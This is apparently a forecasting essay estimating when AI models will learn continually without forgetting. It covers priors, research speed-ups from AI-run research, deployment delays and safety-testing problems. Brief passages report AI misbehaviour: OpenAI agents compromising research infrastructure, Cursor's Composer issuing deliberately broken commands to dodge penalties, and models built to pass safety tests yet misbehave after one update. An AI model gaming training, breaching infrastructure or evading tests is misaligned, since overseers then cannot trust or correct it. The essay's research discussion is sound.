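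If total research effort grows 20% a year, 100 researcher-years of past work become 249 after five years. The new work makes up 149 of those 249, so the chance of success in that time is about 60%. With 40% growth it is 81%. The chance reaches 50% when total effort has doubled, which takes 3.8 years at 20% growth and 2.1 years at 40%. A comment under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* similarly argues that if the number of people wondering when AI will arrive grows exponentially, the median one lives only one doubling time before it arrives.

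The starting date matters much less in this version because most of the effort is recent. If effort grows 20% a year, moving its start from long ago to 2020 raises the chance of success within five years only from 60% to 69%.

These high figures depend on a number of assumptions:

- The problem has a solution, and researchers will find it if they keep working.
- Effort counts equally whenever people spend it. A year of work on a tiny network in 1989 counts as much as a year of work on a large language model today. If recent work is more useful, the chance is higher.
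- Twice the effort brings twice the chance of success in a short period. In practice teams repeat each other's work and try the easy ideas first, which makes the chance lower.
- Failed work leaves nothing useful behind. If partial results make later attempts easier, the chance is higher.
- Effort has grown at the same rate for a long time and will go on doing so.
- Before the first attempt, every rate of success was equally likely, with no upper limit. This makes an early solution look very probable.
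- The published record is complete, so no earlier demonstration has gone unnoticed.

A forecaster using the formula in 1989 would have given a 99.9% chance of a solution by 2026, assuming 20% growth throughout. The formula also gives a 60% chance for every five-year stretch, no matter how many have already failed. Actual growth may have been slower in the early years, but it is hard to defend a formula that doesn't lower its estimate after repeated failures.

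Davidson rejects this way of counting for the same reason. If every researcher-year has the same chance of producing human-level AI and the number of researcher-years keeps growing exponentially, a forecaster would stay just as hopeful about the next year even after a million years of failure. He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100.

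He bases this on a standard economic model of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L\,A^{\varphi}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier progress makes further progress easier, and if it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. As long as φ is below 1, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% when φ = 0.5. Davidson then assumes that each such step has the same chance of bringing success.

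With this change, the forecast for forgetting returns to about 12%, the figure based on calendar years since 1989, if effort grows steadily, because equal percentage increases then take equal amounts of time. Growth raises the chance only if it speeds up. Suppose effort grew by 10% a year until now and will grow by 40% a year from now on. Each future year would then contain about 3.5 times as many of these equal increases as a past year, so the next five years would count as 17.7 past years. The chance would be 17.7/(37 + 17.7), or 32%.

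The gap between 12% and 60% therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about returns to research. The higher figure is closer if ten times as many researchers try ten times as many useful ideas, and the lower one is closer if they mostly work on the same few. Experiments on forgetting are fairly cheap and teams can run them in parallel, which favours an estimate above the calendar figure. But a rule that gave a 99.9% probability of success by now deserves very little weight.

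### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report uses this approach most fully. He calls its results semi-informative priors because they use some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works or how well it performs. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that human-level AI has not arrived, and he asks what that person would reasonably believe.

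A forecaster has to choose a starting date, a definition of a trial and two further numbers. The more important of these is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first trial, which Laplace fixes at 50%. The other is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly confidence falls as failures add up. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

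$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/150. With half a virtual success it falls to 1/200, and with ten it barely moves, to 1/105. Davidson chose between such values by asking which change seemed reasonable, and settled on the range from a half to one. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

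$$P = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. A smaller first-trial probability makes the forecast more cautious but less sensitive to failure, because failures are less surprising to someone who expected a long wait.

For human-level AI, Laplace's rule would give a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability, 1/300 a year, gives 4%. The figure rises to 8% when he counts percentage increases in research as trials instead of years, and to 15% when he counts increases in the computing power used for the largest model. His average over several versions is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. That average falls to 4.6% when he assumes that human-level AI will not arrive by 2025.

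The report drew several objections. The economist Robin Hanson, one of its reviewers, opened *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. The commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* who saw no clear-cut "first trial" in research also called the method useless.

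Another objection, which Davidson discussed with the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, is that discoveries build on each other, unlike throws of a die, so success is nearly impossible in the first years and becomes likelier later. Davidson tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After 20 to 50 years, these models gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because by then only one step might be left. This answers the objection fairly well for forgetting if the count starts in 1989, but less well if it starts in 2020, because six years is still within the early period when the simpler model is too optimistic.

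The probability also depends on how many breakthroughs are still needed, which is unknown. If two independent breakthroughs were both missing after 64 years of trying, Laplace's 20% would fall to 4%, and with three it would be 0.8%. For forgetting, there is some evidence for a higher probability, since the remaining task may be to combine methods that already partly work.

The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence of technical progress. He presents his result as a starting point that a forecaster should adjust with such evidence. A single percentage also doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. A coin that a laboratory has found to be fair and an untested coin both get 50% for heads, but ten heads in a row should change the estimate much more for the untested coin.

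### Semi-informative figures for forgetting

This method requires a first-trial probability for problems like forgetting. If the forecaster assumes one virtual success, the 30% ten-year chance from the comparison classes corresponds to a first-year probability of about 1/24.

Counting from 1989, the chance of success in the next year has fallen from 1/24 to about 1/61. The chance over the next five years is 7.7% counting from 1989 and 14.6% counting from 2020. The later start roughly doubles the five-year chance, whereas under Laplace's rule it nearly quadrupled it. With half a virtual success and the same 30% for the first ten years, the five-year chances would be 5% from 1989 and 13% from 2020. With a full virtual success, they would be 6% and 8% using the sceptic's 17% from the last section, and 9% and 19% using the optimist's 40%.

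A forecaster who cannot decide between the two dates can use both. Davidson recommends giving each version of a model an initial weight, then adjusting the weights by how well each version predicted the failures so far. The version that starts the count in 1989 would have given a 39% chance of no solution by now, while the version that starts in 2020, on the view that serious attempts only became possible then, would have given 80%. If the two start with equal weight, the adjusted weights are about one-third for 1989 and two-thirds for 2020, and the combined chance of a solution in the next five years is 12%.

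These figures do not account for fast growth in research. Davidson's adjustment assumes that the calendar version suits a field where effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. A faster-growing field completes more trials each year. At 20% growth, one year counts as about 4.3 ordinary years, because ln 1.2 is 4.3 times ln 1.043. The five-year chance becomes 11% counting from 1989 and 31% counting from 2020, and combining them with the same weights as before gives 26%.

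That adjustment is probably too generous. Half the weight in the 30% came from machine-learning problems, where effort already grew faster than in American research as a whole. If 11% growth was typical of the comparison cases, the figure from 2020 drops from 31% to about 21%.

### If the current approach cannot work

Everything so far assumes that a solution exists. People keep learning all their lives, so continual learning is possible in some form. But it may be impossible within the current approach, in which a lab trains one large network and then tries to keep adjusting its weights.

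Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that failures will continue forever. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* reports that the biologist Haldane proposed an alternative that gives this possibility a positive probability, and that the mathematician Harold Jeffreys proposed nearly the same rule a year later. A more direct method is to start with some probability that the problem is unsolvable and raise it as failures accumulate.

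Suppose a forecaster in 1989 gave this a 20% chance and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. If the problem is unsolvable, 37 failures are certain. If it is solvable, the rule gave them a chance of only 1/38. The updated chance that the problem is unsolvable is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times\frac{1}{38}} \approx 90\%$$

The five-year chance of a solution falls from 11.6% to 1.1%. The drop comes from the rule's early optimism and is not good evidence about forgetting. Someone who gave a 50% chance of success in the first year can hardly explain 37 failures except by concluding that the task is impossible. Davidson found the same effect for human-level AI. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance that it was impossible rose from an initial 20% to 67% by 2020, and he considered this a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

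The value of 1/24 for forgetting meets that condition and gives a milder update. The chance that the current approach cannot work rises from 20% to 39% if we count from 1989, and to 24% if we count from 2020. The five-year chance of a solution falls to 5% and 11%, respectively.

The plain continuous and effort-weighted formulas do not give a stable probability that the problem is unsolvable. With shorter periods, they would have predicted early success more strongly, so the failure to date counts more heavily against the problem being solvable. In the limit, any initial doubt becomes certainty that it is unsolvable. A forecaster who uses these formulas therefore has to supply a current probability that the problem is unsolvable. If that probability is 20%, the effort-weighted 60% becomes 48%, and the 81% becomes 65%.

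Even if the current approach cannot work, a different kind of network might succeed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 39% chance that the current approach cannot work, and a 5% chance that a new one would then succeed within five years, this possibility adds about two percentage points to the total probability.

### Results under each choice

The table gives chances from late 2026 onwards. The last column assumes an initial 20% chance that the current approach cannot work and updates that figure on the failures so far. The rows with a first-trial probability of 1/24 deserve the most weight, because the other rules either predicted that success would have come long ago or start from a 50% chance in the first period. Among the 1/24 rows, the choice between calendar time and research effort now matters about as much as the starting date.

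| Method | Counting from | Next year | Next five years | Five years, if the approach may not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, yearly periods | 1989 | 3% | 12% | 1% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly periods | 2020 | 13% | 42% | 15% |
| Continuous version | 1989 | 3% | 12% | no stable answer |
| Continuous version | 2020 | 14% | 45% | no stable answer |
| Equal chance per unit of effort, 20% growth | long ago | 17% | 60% | no stable answer |
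| Equal chance per unit of effort, 40% growth | long ago | 29% | 81% | no stable answer |
| First-trial probability of 1/24, calendar years | 1989 | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| First-trial probability of 1/24, calendar years | 2020 | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| First-trial probability of 1/24, percentage increases in effort, 20% growth | 1989 | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| First-trial probability of 1/24, percentage increases in effort, 20% growth | 2020 | 8% | 31% | 20% |

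## Adjusting for growing effort and AI-run research

The calendar-year estimates for forgetting treat 2027 like any earlier year. They will be too low if more people now work on the problem, or if AI helps each of them get more done. A forecaster can correct for both with a speed multiplier, which is how many years of research at the old pace researchers complete in one calendar year. With a multiplier of 2, the next five years count as ten. The multiplier should not be applied to the effort-based estimates, which already include growth.

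### New companies, papers and teams

At least eight startups are trying to build AI that keeps learning while in use. Trajectory, Engram and Devotion AI Labs sell to businesses or plan to. Sutton's Oak Lab is aiming for a model with a trillion weights that never stops learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Kahn's *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026) describes three more: Hooker's Adaption Labs, Core Automation and Ineffable Intelligence. NeoCognition raised $40 million in April, according to Doolpa's *NeoCognition Emerges From Stealth With $40M Seed to Build Self-Learning AI Agents* (2026).

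Most of these companies appeared within the past year, so a growth rate based on their number would be enormous and mean very little. Some of the effort has only moved from existing labs, as when Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to start Core Automation and David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. The companies also have different goals. Adaption Labs wants to adjust how a model behaves without changing its core weights, partly by choosing among small add-ons trained in advance, so its success might not meet the method milestone. The companies can also be very small. WIRED put Trajectory's team at 11 researchers and engineers, and eight companies of that size would employ fewer than 90 people.

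Counts of papers are no better at measuring effort. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for note-taking systems as well as weight updates, so the count can rise without any more work on forgetting. AI has also made papers easy to produce, so a paper no longer represents a fixed amount of human work. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one night, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

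The best measure of effort would be the number of people working on continual learning inside the largest labs, but labs seldom publish such figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented work on safety and alignment at the company rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into the field. A lab that made continual learning a priority could probably shift people to it just as fast.

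None of this yields a reliable growth rate, so the forecaster has to assume one. The last section used 11% a year as the typical growth rate in the comparison cases. If each percentage increase in total effort counts equally, a year of 17% growth counts as 1.5 years in those cases, and a year of 23% growth counts as two. Effort on forgetting may now be growing faster than that, but the comparison cases also had booms, and few fields sustain one for five years.

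### What the measures of AI-run research count

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI models by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

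Research does not get ten times faster as a result, partly because a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

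The time horizon also mainly covers work that a computer can grade. METR added tasks that need judgement to its November tests, and the results were worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This weakness matters for continual learning because a large part of the problem is designing tests that reveal gradual damage.

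OpenAI's figures come from its own researchers' work. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts the horizon in real work at around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The ratio is rough because the models and the standards for success differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a good case about the level, but the success rate still doubled in seven months, which is fast progress. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at launching them (35%), and research on forgetting involves a great deal of both.

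METR has also tested AI on a real research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed and spend most of that time on ideas that fail. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Labs have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence of how difficult original research is than of AI's current limit.

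Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If human time were the only limit on output and supervising Claude took none of it, people would do 74% of the work and total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what they could do alone. But Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

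### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The closest thing to a direct measure of research speed is METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. They compared how fast its models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose in the previous 19 months. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Allowing for other sources of error, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

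METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' own estimates of productivity gains, which reached twelvefold in informal polls. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

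A separate calculation gives a similar result. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job has not sped up, a standard economic model puts the gain in total output at the square root of 8, or 2.83. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt suggested:

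$$\text{research speed} = \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{computing power}^{0.45}$$

If computing power stays the same, 2.83 times as much labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. The estimate would be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if much of the code is barely useful, and Kwa thinks both are plausible.

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports a lower estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run, which would normally bring a one-off jump in benchmark scores, and that allowing for this jump leaves progress only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on the redacted evidence. Even if METR is right, its figure covers well-specified tasks. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned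 that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Twice the old pace is therefore a reasonable estimate for the part of continual-learning research that consists of writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, but it is probably too high for the rest.

### Mathematics as a test of the old base rates

AI has already pushed the rate at which open problems in mathematics are resolved far above its historical base rate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 were resolved over time. The previous record for a full year was four. In the six months before December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

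The list also includes problems that are still open, so a forecaster can compare the number solved with the AI Impacts rate for conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year. At that rate, a hundred problems would produce about 0.3 solutions in six months. The actual number was roughly a hundred times higher, a gap far too large to be explained by differences between the two lists. Old problems were solved along with newer ones. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, people announced disproofs of a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one in the last days of July.

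AI seems able to find the kind of new idea that continual learning might need, at least in mathematics. Fast, brute-force work is well suited to finding counterexamples, but these made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

AI succeeded in mathematics partly because each attempt took little computing. OpenAI's October proofs took about three hours of computing each, and it got results on about 9% of the problems it tried. For an earlier set of ten results, a comment on Understanding AI guessed that at most 1% to 5% of attempts had worked. Such success rates are good enough when a lab can make many attempts. If one idea in a hundred works, 4,000 attempts produce about 40 successes, whereas 20 attempts have an 82% chance of producing none.

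Math results are also easier to check, because a computer can verify a formal proof, which then stays correct, while a method for updating weights has to be tested by experiment. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is partly protected from AI because experiments settle its questions. Machine learning is somewhere between math and physics, since it also depends on experiments, but they run on computers. The method milestone requires lessons spread over at least 30 days, 240 times as long as OpenAI's three hours, and then checks by an outside group.

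However, most ideas don't need a full-scale trial. O'Neill and colleagues saw serious forgetting with only a 4-billion-weight model and twenty facts, and an AI system could run many such experiments at once and discard the failures. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. Small experiments like these could well go much faster. But a method that works on small models could still fail on a large one, or fail only after hundreds of updates.

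The record from mathematics is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but a hundredfold multiplier for continual learning would be far too high. The conjectures should stay at 6% in the table of comparison classes, because raising that figure and then applying a speed multiplier would count the same acceleration twice.

### The argument that years will shrink to months

If AI speeds up AI research, the next AI arrives sooner and speeds up research even more. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year (quoted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, Mother Jones, 2026). On that reading, AI would soon do decades of human research on forgetting in months.

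Suppose research now runs at twice the old speed, and one more year's worth of old-style progress would double the speed again. At the current speed that progress takes six months. What happens next depends on how much progress each further doubling requires:

| Progress needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
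| Twice as much | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three times as much | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |

In the top row, all further doublings would fit into a single year. That can't literally happen, but it describes explosive growth that continues until it hits some limit. In the bottom row, research keeps getting faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The disagreement is largely about how quickly ideas get harder to find, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to settle it. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

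Limited computing power would weaken the feedback. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes research only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. But Kwa says computing power triples every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. Continual-learning research would have to compete for computing power with every other project that a lab's AI researchers propose.

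**Tests that take elapsed time** set a firmer limit. If a share *w* of the time consists of waiting that AI cannot shorten, and everything else goes *s* times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed} = \frac{1}{w+\frac{1-w}{s}}$$

If a quarter of research time is spent waiting, doing the rest ten times as fast makes research only about three times as fast overall, and even unlimited AI help with the rest couldn't make it more than four times as fast. For continual learning, the waiting includes large training runs and the weeks needed to see whether a model stays stable. Labs can reduce this share by testing several methods in parallel, but a 30-day stability test will still take 30 days.

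**Deliberate slowdowns** have had little effect so far. Fortune (2026) reported that in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division backed Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. The clearest pause came after OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, about 4% of a year, on its newest models intended for release.

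A future agreement to limit AI progress might also fail to cover continual learning. OpenAI has proposed tracking progress by perplexity, measured on a model before its post-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that this ignores at least half of what makes models capable. A limit based on perplexity would hardly restrict a lab that kept its base model the same and worked on updating the weights afterwards.

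### Three speed multipliers

A multiplier for the next five years combines the growth in effort with the formula for waiting time. The forecaster divides the effort factor by *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a year from growth in effort | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Average speed of work that AI can accelerate (*s*) | 1.4 | 3 | 10 |
| Share of time spent waiting (*w*) | 30% | 25% | 10% |
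| **Speed multiplier, rounded** | **1.25** | **3** | **10** |
| Chance of a solution within five years | 15% | 29% | 57% |

The last row applies each multiplier to the combined estimate from the previous section, which was 12% without any speed-up. It keeps the same weights for the 1989 and 2020 starting dates and assumes the current approach can work.

The low case uses Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores and assumes that AI's contribution stops growing. It also assumes that the new companies add little, because they mostly employ people who would have worked on AI anyway. This case would make sense if a stable method depends on a new idea that AI is no better at finding than people are.

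In the middle case, AI-assisted work starts at about twice the old speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, and averages three times the old speed over the five years. This cautious reading of the recent trend allows for the poor results on judgement tasks and for the possibility that labs use most of the extra capacity on other problems.

The high case requires the feedback to continue for several years before limited computing power or harder ideas slow it down. Labs would also have to run most stability tests in parallel. A tenfold average would be extraordinary by historical standards, but after what happened in mathematics it can't be dismissed. The multiplier could exceed 10 if AI took over nearly all research by 2028. Above 10, though, waiting time would matter more than research speed.

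The middle case is the best single choice, though it is too high for a forecaster who expects the labs to agree on a slowdown. If AI-assisted research ran at the old pace for two of the five years and at three times that pace for the other three, it would average 2.2 times the old pace, and the multiplier would be about 2.5. The multiplier should also be smaller for short deadlines, because the acceleration has only begun. If AI-assisted work stays at its current doubled speed, the middle multiplier for 2027 alone is 2.4, which raises the chance of a solution in that year from about 3% to 6%.

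## Estimating the delay between a working method and a released model

After a research team shows that a large model can keep learning, it could be years before anyone can use such a model. A forecaster has to add an estimate of this delay to the date of the method milestone to get the date of the release milestone. The delays for earlier methods give a rough starting point.

### How long four earlier methods took

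Mixture-of-experts layers send each token through only a few parts of a network, so a model can have many more weights without needing much more computation to run. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for language models in January 2017. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro used the technique. People had said a year earlier that GPT-4 used it too, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

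Paul Christiano and colleagues published their method of learning from human feedback in June 2017 and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI used human feedback to train its InstructGPT models, which became the default for its customers in January 2022. For reasoning, a reasonable starting point is STaR, a March 2022 method that trains a model on its own worked solutions when they reach the right answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. For very long inputs, OpenAI researchers showed in April 2019 that a transformer could in principle handle a million tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro later handled inputs of that length.

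| Method | First paper | Leading released model | Delay from first paper | Delay from full-scale demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | January 2017 | February 2024 | 7.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4.6 years | about zero |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | March 2022 | September 2024 | 2.5 years | about zero |
| Million-token inputs | April 2019 | February 2024 | 4.8 years | about zero |

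The median delay from first paper to released model is 4.7 years, with a range from 2.5 to 7.1. The newest method had the shortest delay, but this is weak evidence that delays have shortened, because a method from 2022 that needed seven years would still be unreleased and could not appear in the table. The delays also depend on which paper is counted as the first. Mixtures of experts go back to 1991, which would make that delay 33 years. A paper on spreading long inputs over many processors came out only four months before Gemini 1.5 Pro.

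The last column is more relevant, because the method milestone already requires a frontier-scale model. Google described a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.6 trillion weights in January 2021, three years before Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the other three cases, the first convincing demonstration at full scale was more or less the product itself. OpenAI, for example, published its main InstructGPT paper several weeks after the models became the default. Most of the time between the first paper and the release therefore went into making the method work, which the estimates for the method milestone already cover.

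The table leaves out methods that worked but never reached the market. All four methods it includes produced a model that every user shared and that stayed the same after release, whereas continual learning produces models that keep changing and differ between users.

### Separate weights for each user

A chatbot is cheap to run partly because its users share the same weights. The processor loads a table of weights once and applies it to hundreds of requests together. The operator would lose that saving if each user had their own full copy of the model. Operators usually avoid this by sharing the large model and giving each user a small LoRA add-on.

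The processor can handle the common weights for everyone at once, but it cannot merge different users' add-ons into the same multiplication, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting slowdown for a batch of 256 requests. When the number of different add-ons rose from 8 to 128, the time for each step of writing the answers rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion weights, and from 36 to 80 milliseconds on one with 7 billion.

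Some of that time is wasted because the standard software reserves room for all 256 requests for every add-on, even one that serves only ten. Li and colleagues reserved only as much room for each add-on as the busiest one needed, which cut the time spent on add-ons by 28%. They also switched off each add-on partway through an answer and let the shared model finish. With both changes, the system handled up to three times as many requests, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.9% in relative terms. However, they used add-ons for general tasks such as coding and medical questions. If an add-on holds facts about a user's work, the shared model can't finish a sentence that depends on those facts after the add-on is switched off.

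Storage needs also grow with the number of users. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example with add-ons of 2 gigabytes each, about 1% of the model's size. At that size, one add-on for each of a million users would take up 2 million gigabytes. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found very little overhead from add-ons, but it tested only three.

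Doubling the running time would be a problem for a free chatbot but probably not for a service that replaces hours of skilled work. A lab could also make one add-on per company instead of one per person, or update a single set of weights for everyone, as Cursor does with Composer. So serving costs will probably affect who gets the first version more than when it arrives.

### Safety tests that go out of date

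The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how test results could stop being accurate for a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. Most people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in. After thousands of conversations, it may also give in to someone who wants to write malware, even though nobody has attacked it.

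Small models do lose some of their safety training in this way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Across the six possible orders of the tasks, both models complied with more harmful requests after the training than before it.

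The remedy was to mix 500 safety examples into the 5,000 training examples for each task. When the 7-billion-weight model trained on the correct responses to these examples, its rate of compliance with harmful requests was 51 percentage points below the original level, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53 points. When it instead learned to match the original model's predictions on the same examples, both rates changed by only about 5 points. That is a good result for three tasks, but a service that updates its model daily would need it to hold over hundreds of updates. *SafeAnchor* (2026) notes that earlier remedies dealt with only a single round of fine-tuning.

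A lab can also test the model again after each update, as Cursor does with Composer, but automatic tests find only the problems someone thought to test for. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty because the training process discarded those examples.

Testing also has a mathematical limit. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after an update, because models that give identical answers can respond differently to the same training. Suppose one small network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 6 and then by 1. Both multiply by 6 overall, so their answers are identical. But training adjusts the inner numbers, and the same small correction changes the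 second network's overall result almost three times as much (6² + 1² = 37, compared with 2² + 3² = 13). Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues also trained language models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved, as intended, after a single harmless training step. Because they did this deliberately, it is weak evidence of how often it would happen by accident.

Testing becomes much harder if each user's copy of a model has different weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every update. They propose letting copies learn for long periods in simulated workplaces, pausing them regularly for tests, and using the records to train a monitor that predicts how a live copy will change. The monitor could pause or reverse learning when its predictions became unreliable. Their main worry is that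 tiny differences in experience may lead to very different behavior, making copies hard to predict, much as small disturbances limit weather forecasts. So far this is a proposal without a working system.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, consider the loss of certification a bigger problem than computing time. Their remedy uses rounding. A compressed model may store each weight as one of only 16 values, so a stored 0.30 might stand for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. Training can move the working weight within that interval, say to 0.33, which still rounds to 0.30. The operator can therefore always recover the exact file that passed the tests, and can remove an update by subtracting it.

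The team taught a model with 8 billion weights six tasks in turn, replaying earlier material and issuing a newly rounded file after every second task. The model kept at least 93% of what it first learned on each earlier task. But by the end it was learning only about half as much from a new task as at the start, and its score on one common-sense benchmark had dropped by 13.7 points. The team does not claim that the old test results apply to the updated model. A lab using the method could quickly return to a tested version, which would make a cautious lab more willing to release, but it would still have to test the updates.

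The law allows for models that keep learning. According to the European Commission's page on *Recital 128* of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system does not need a new assessment for changes from continued learning if the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Three months of daily updates might together count as a substantial modification, though a single update hardly would.

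### Private data and hostile users

If one person's conversation changes weights that everybody shares, the model could repeat private details to someone else. Deleting the conversation would not remove those details from the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

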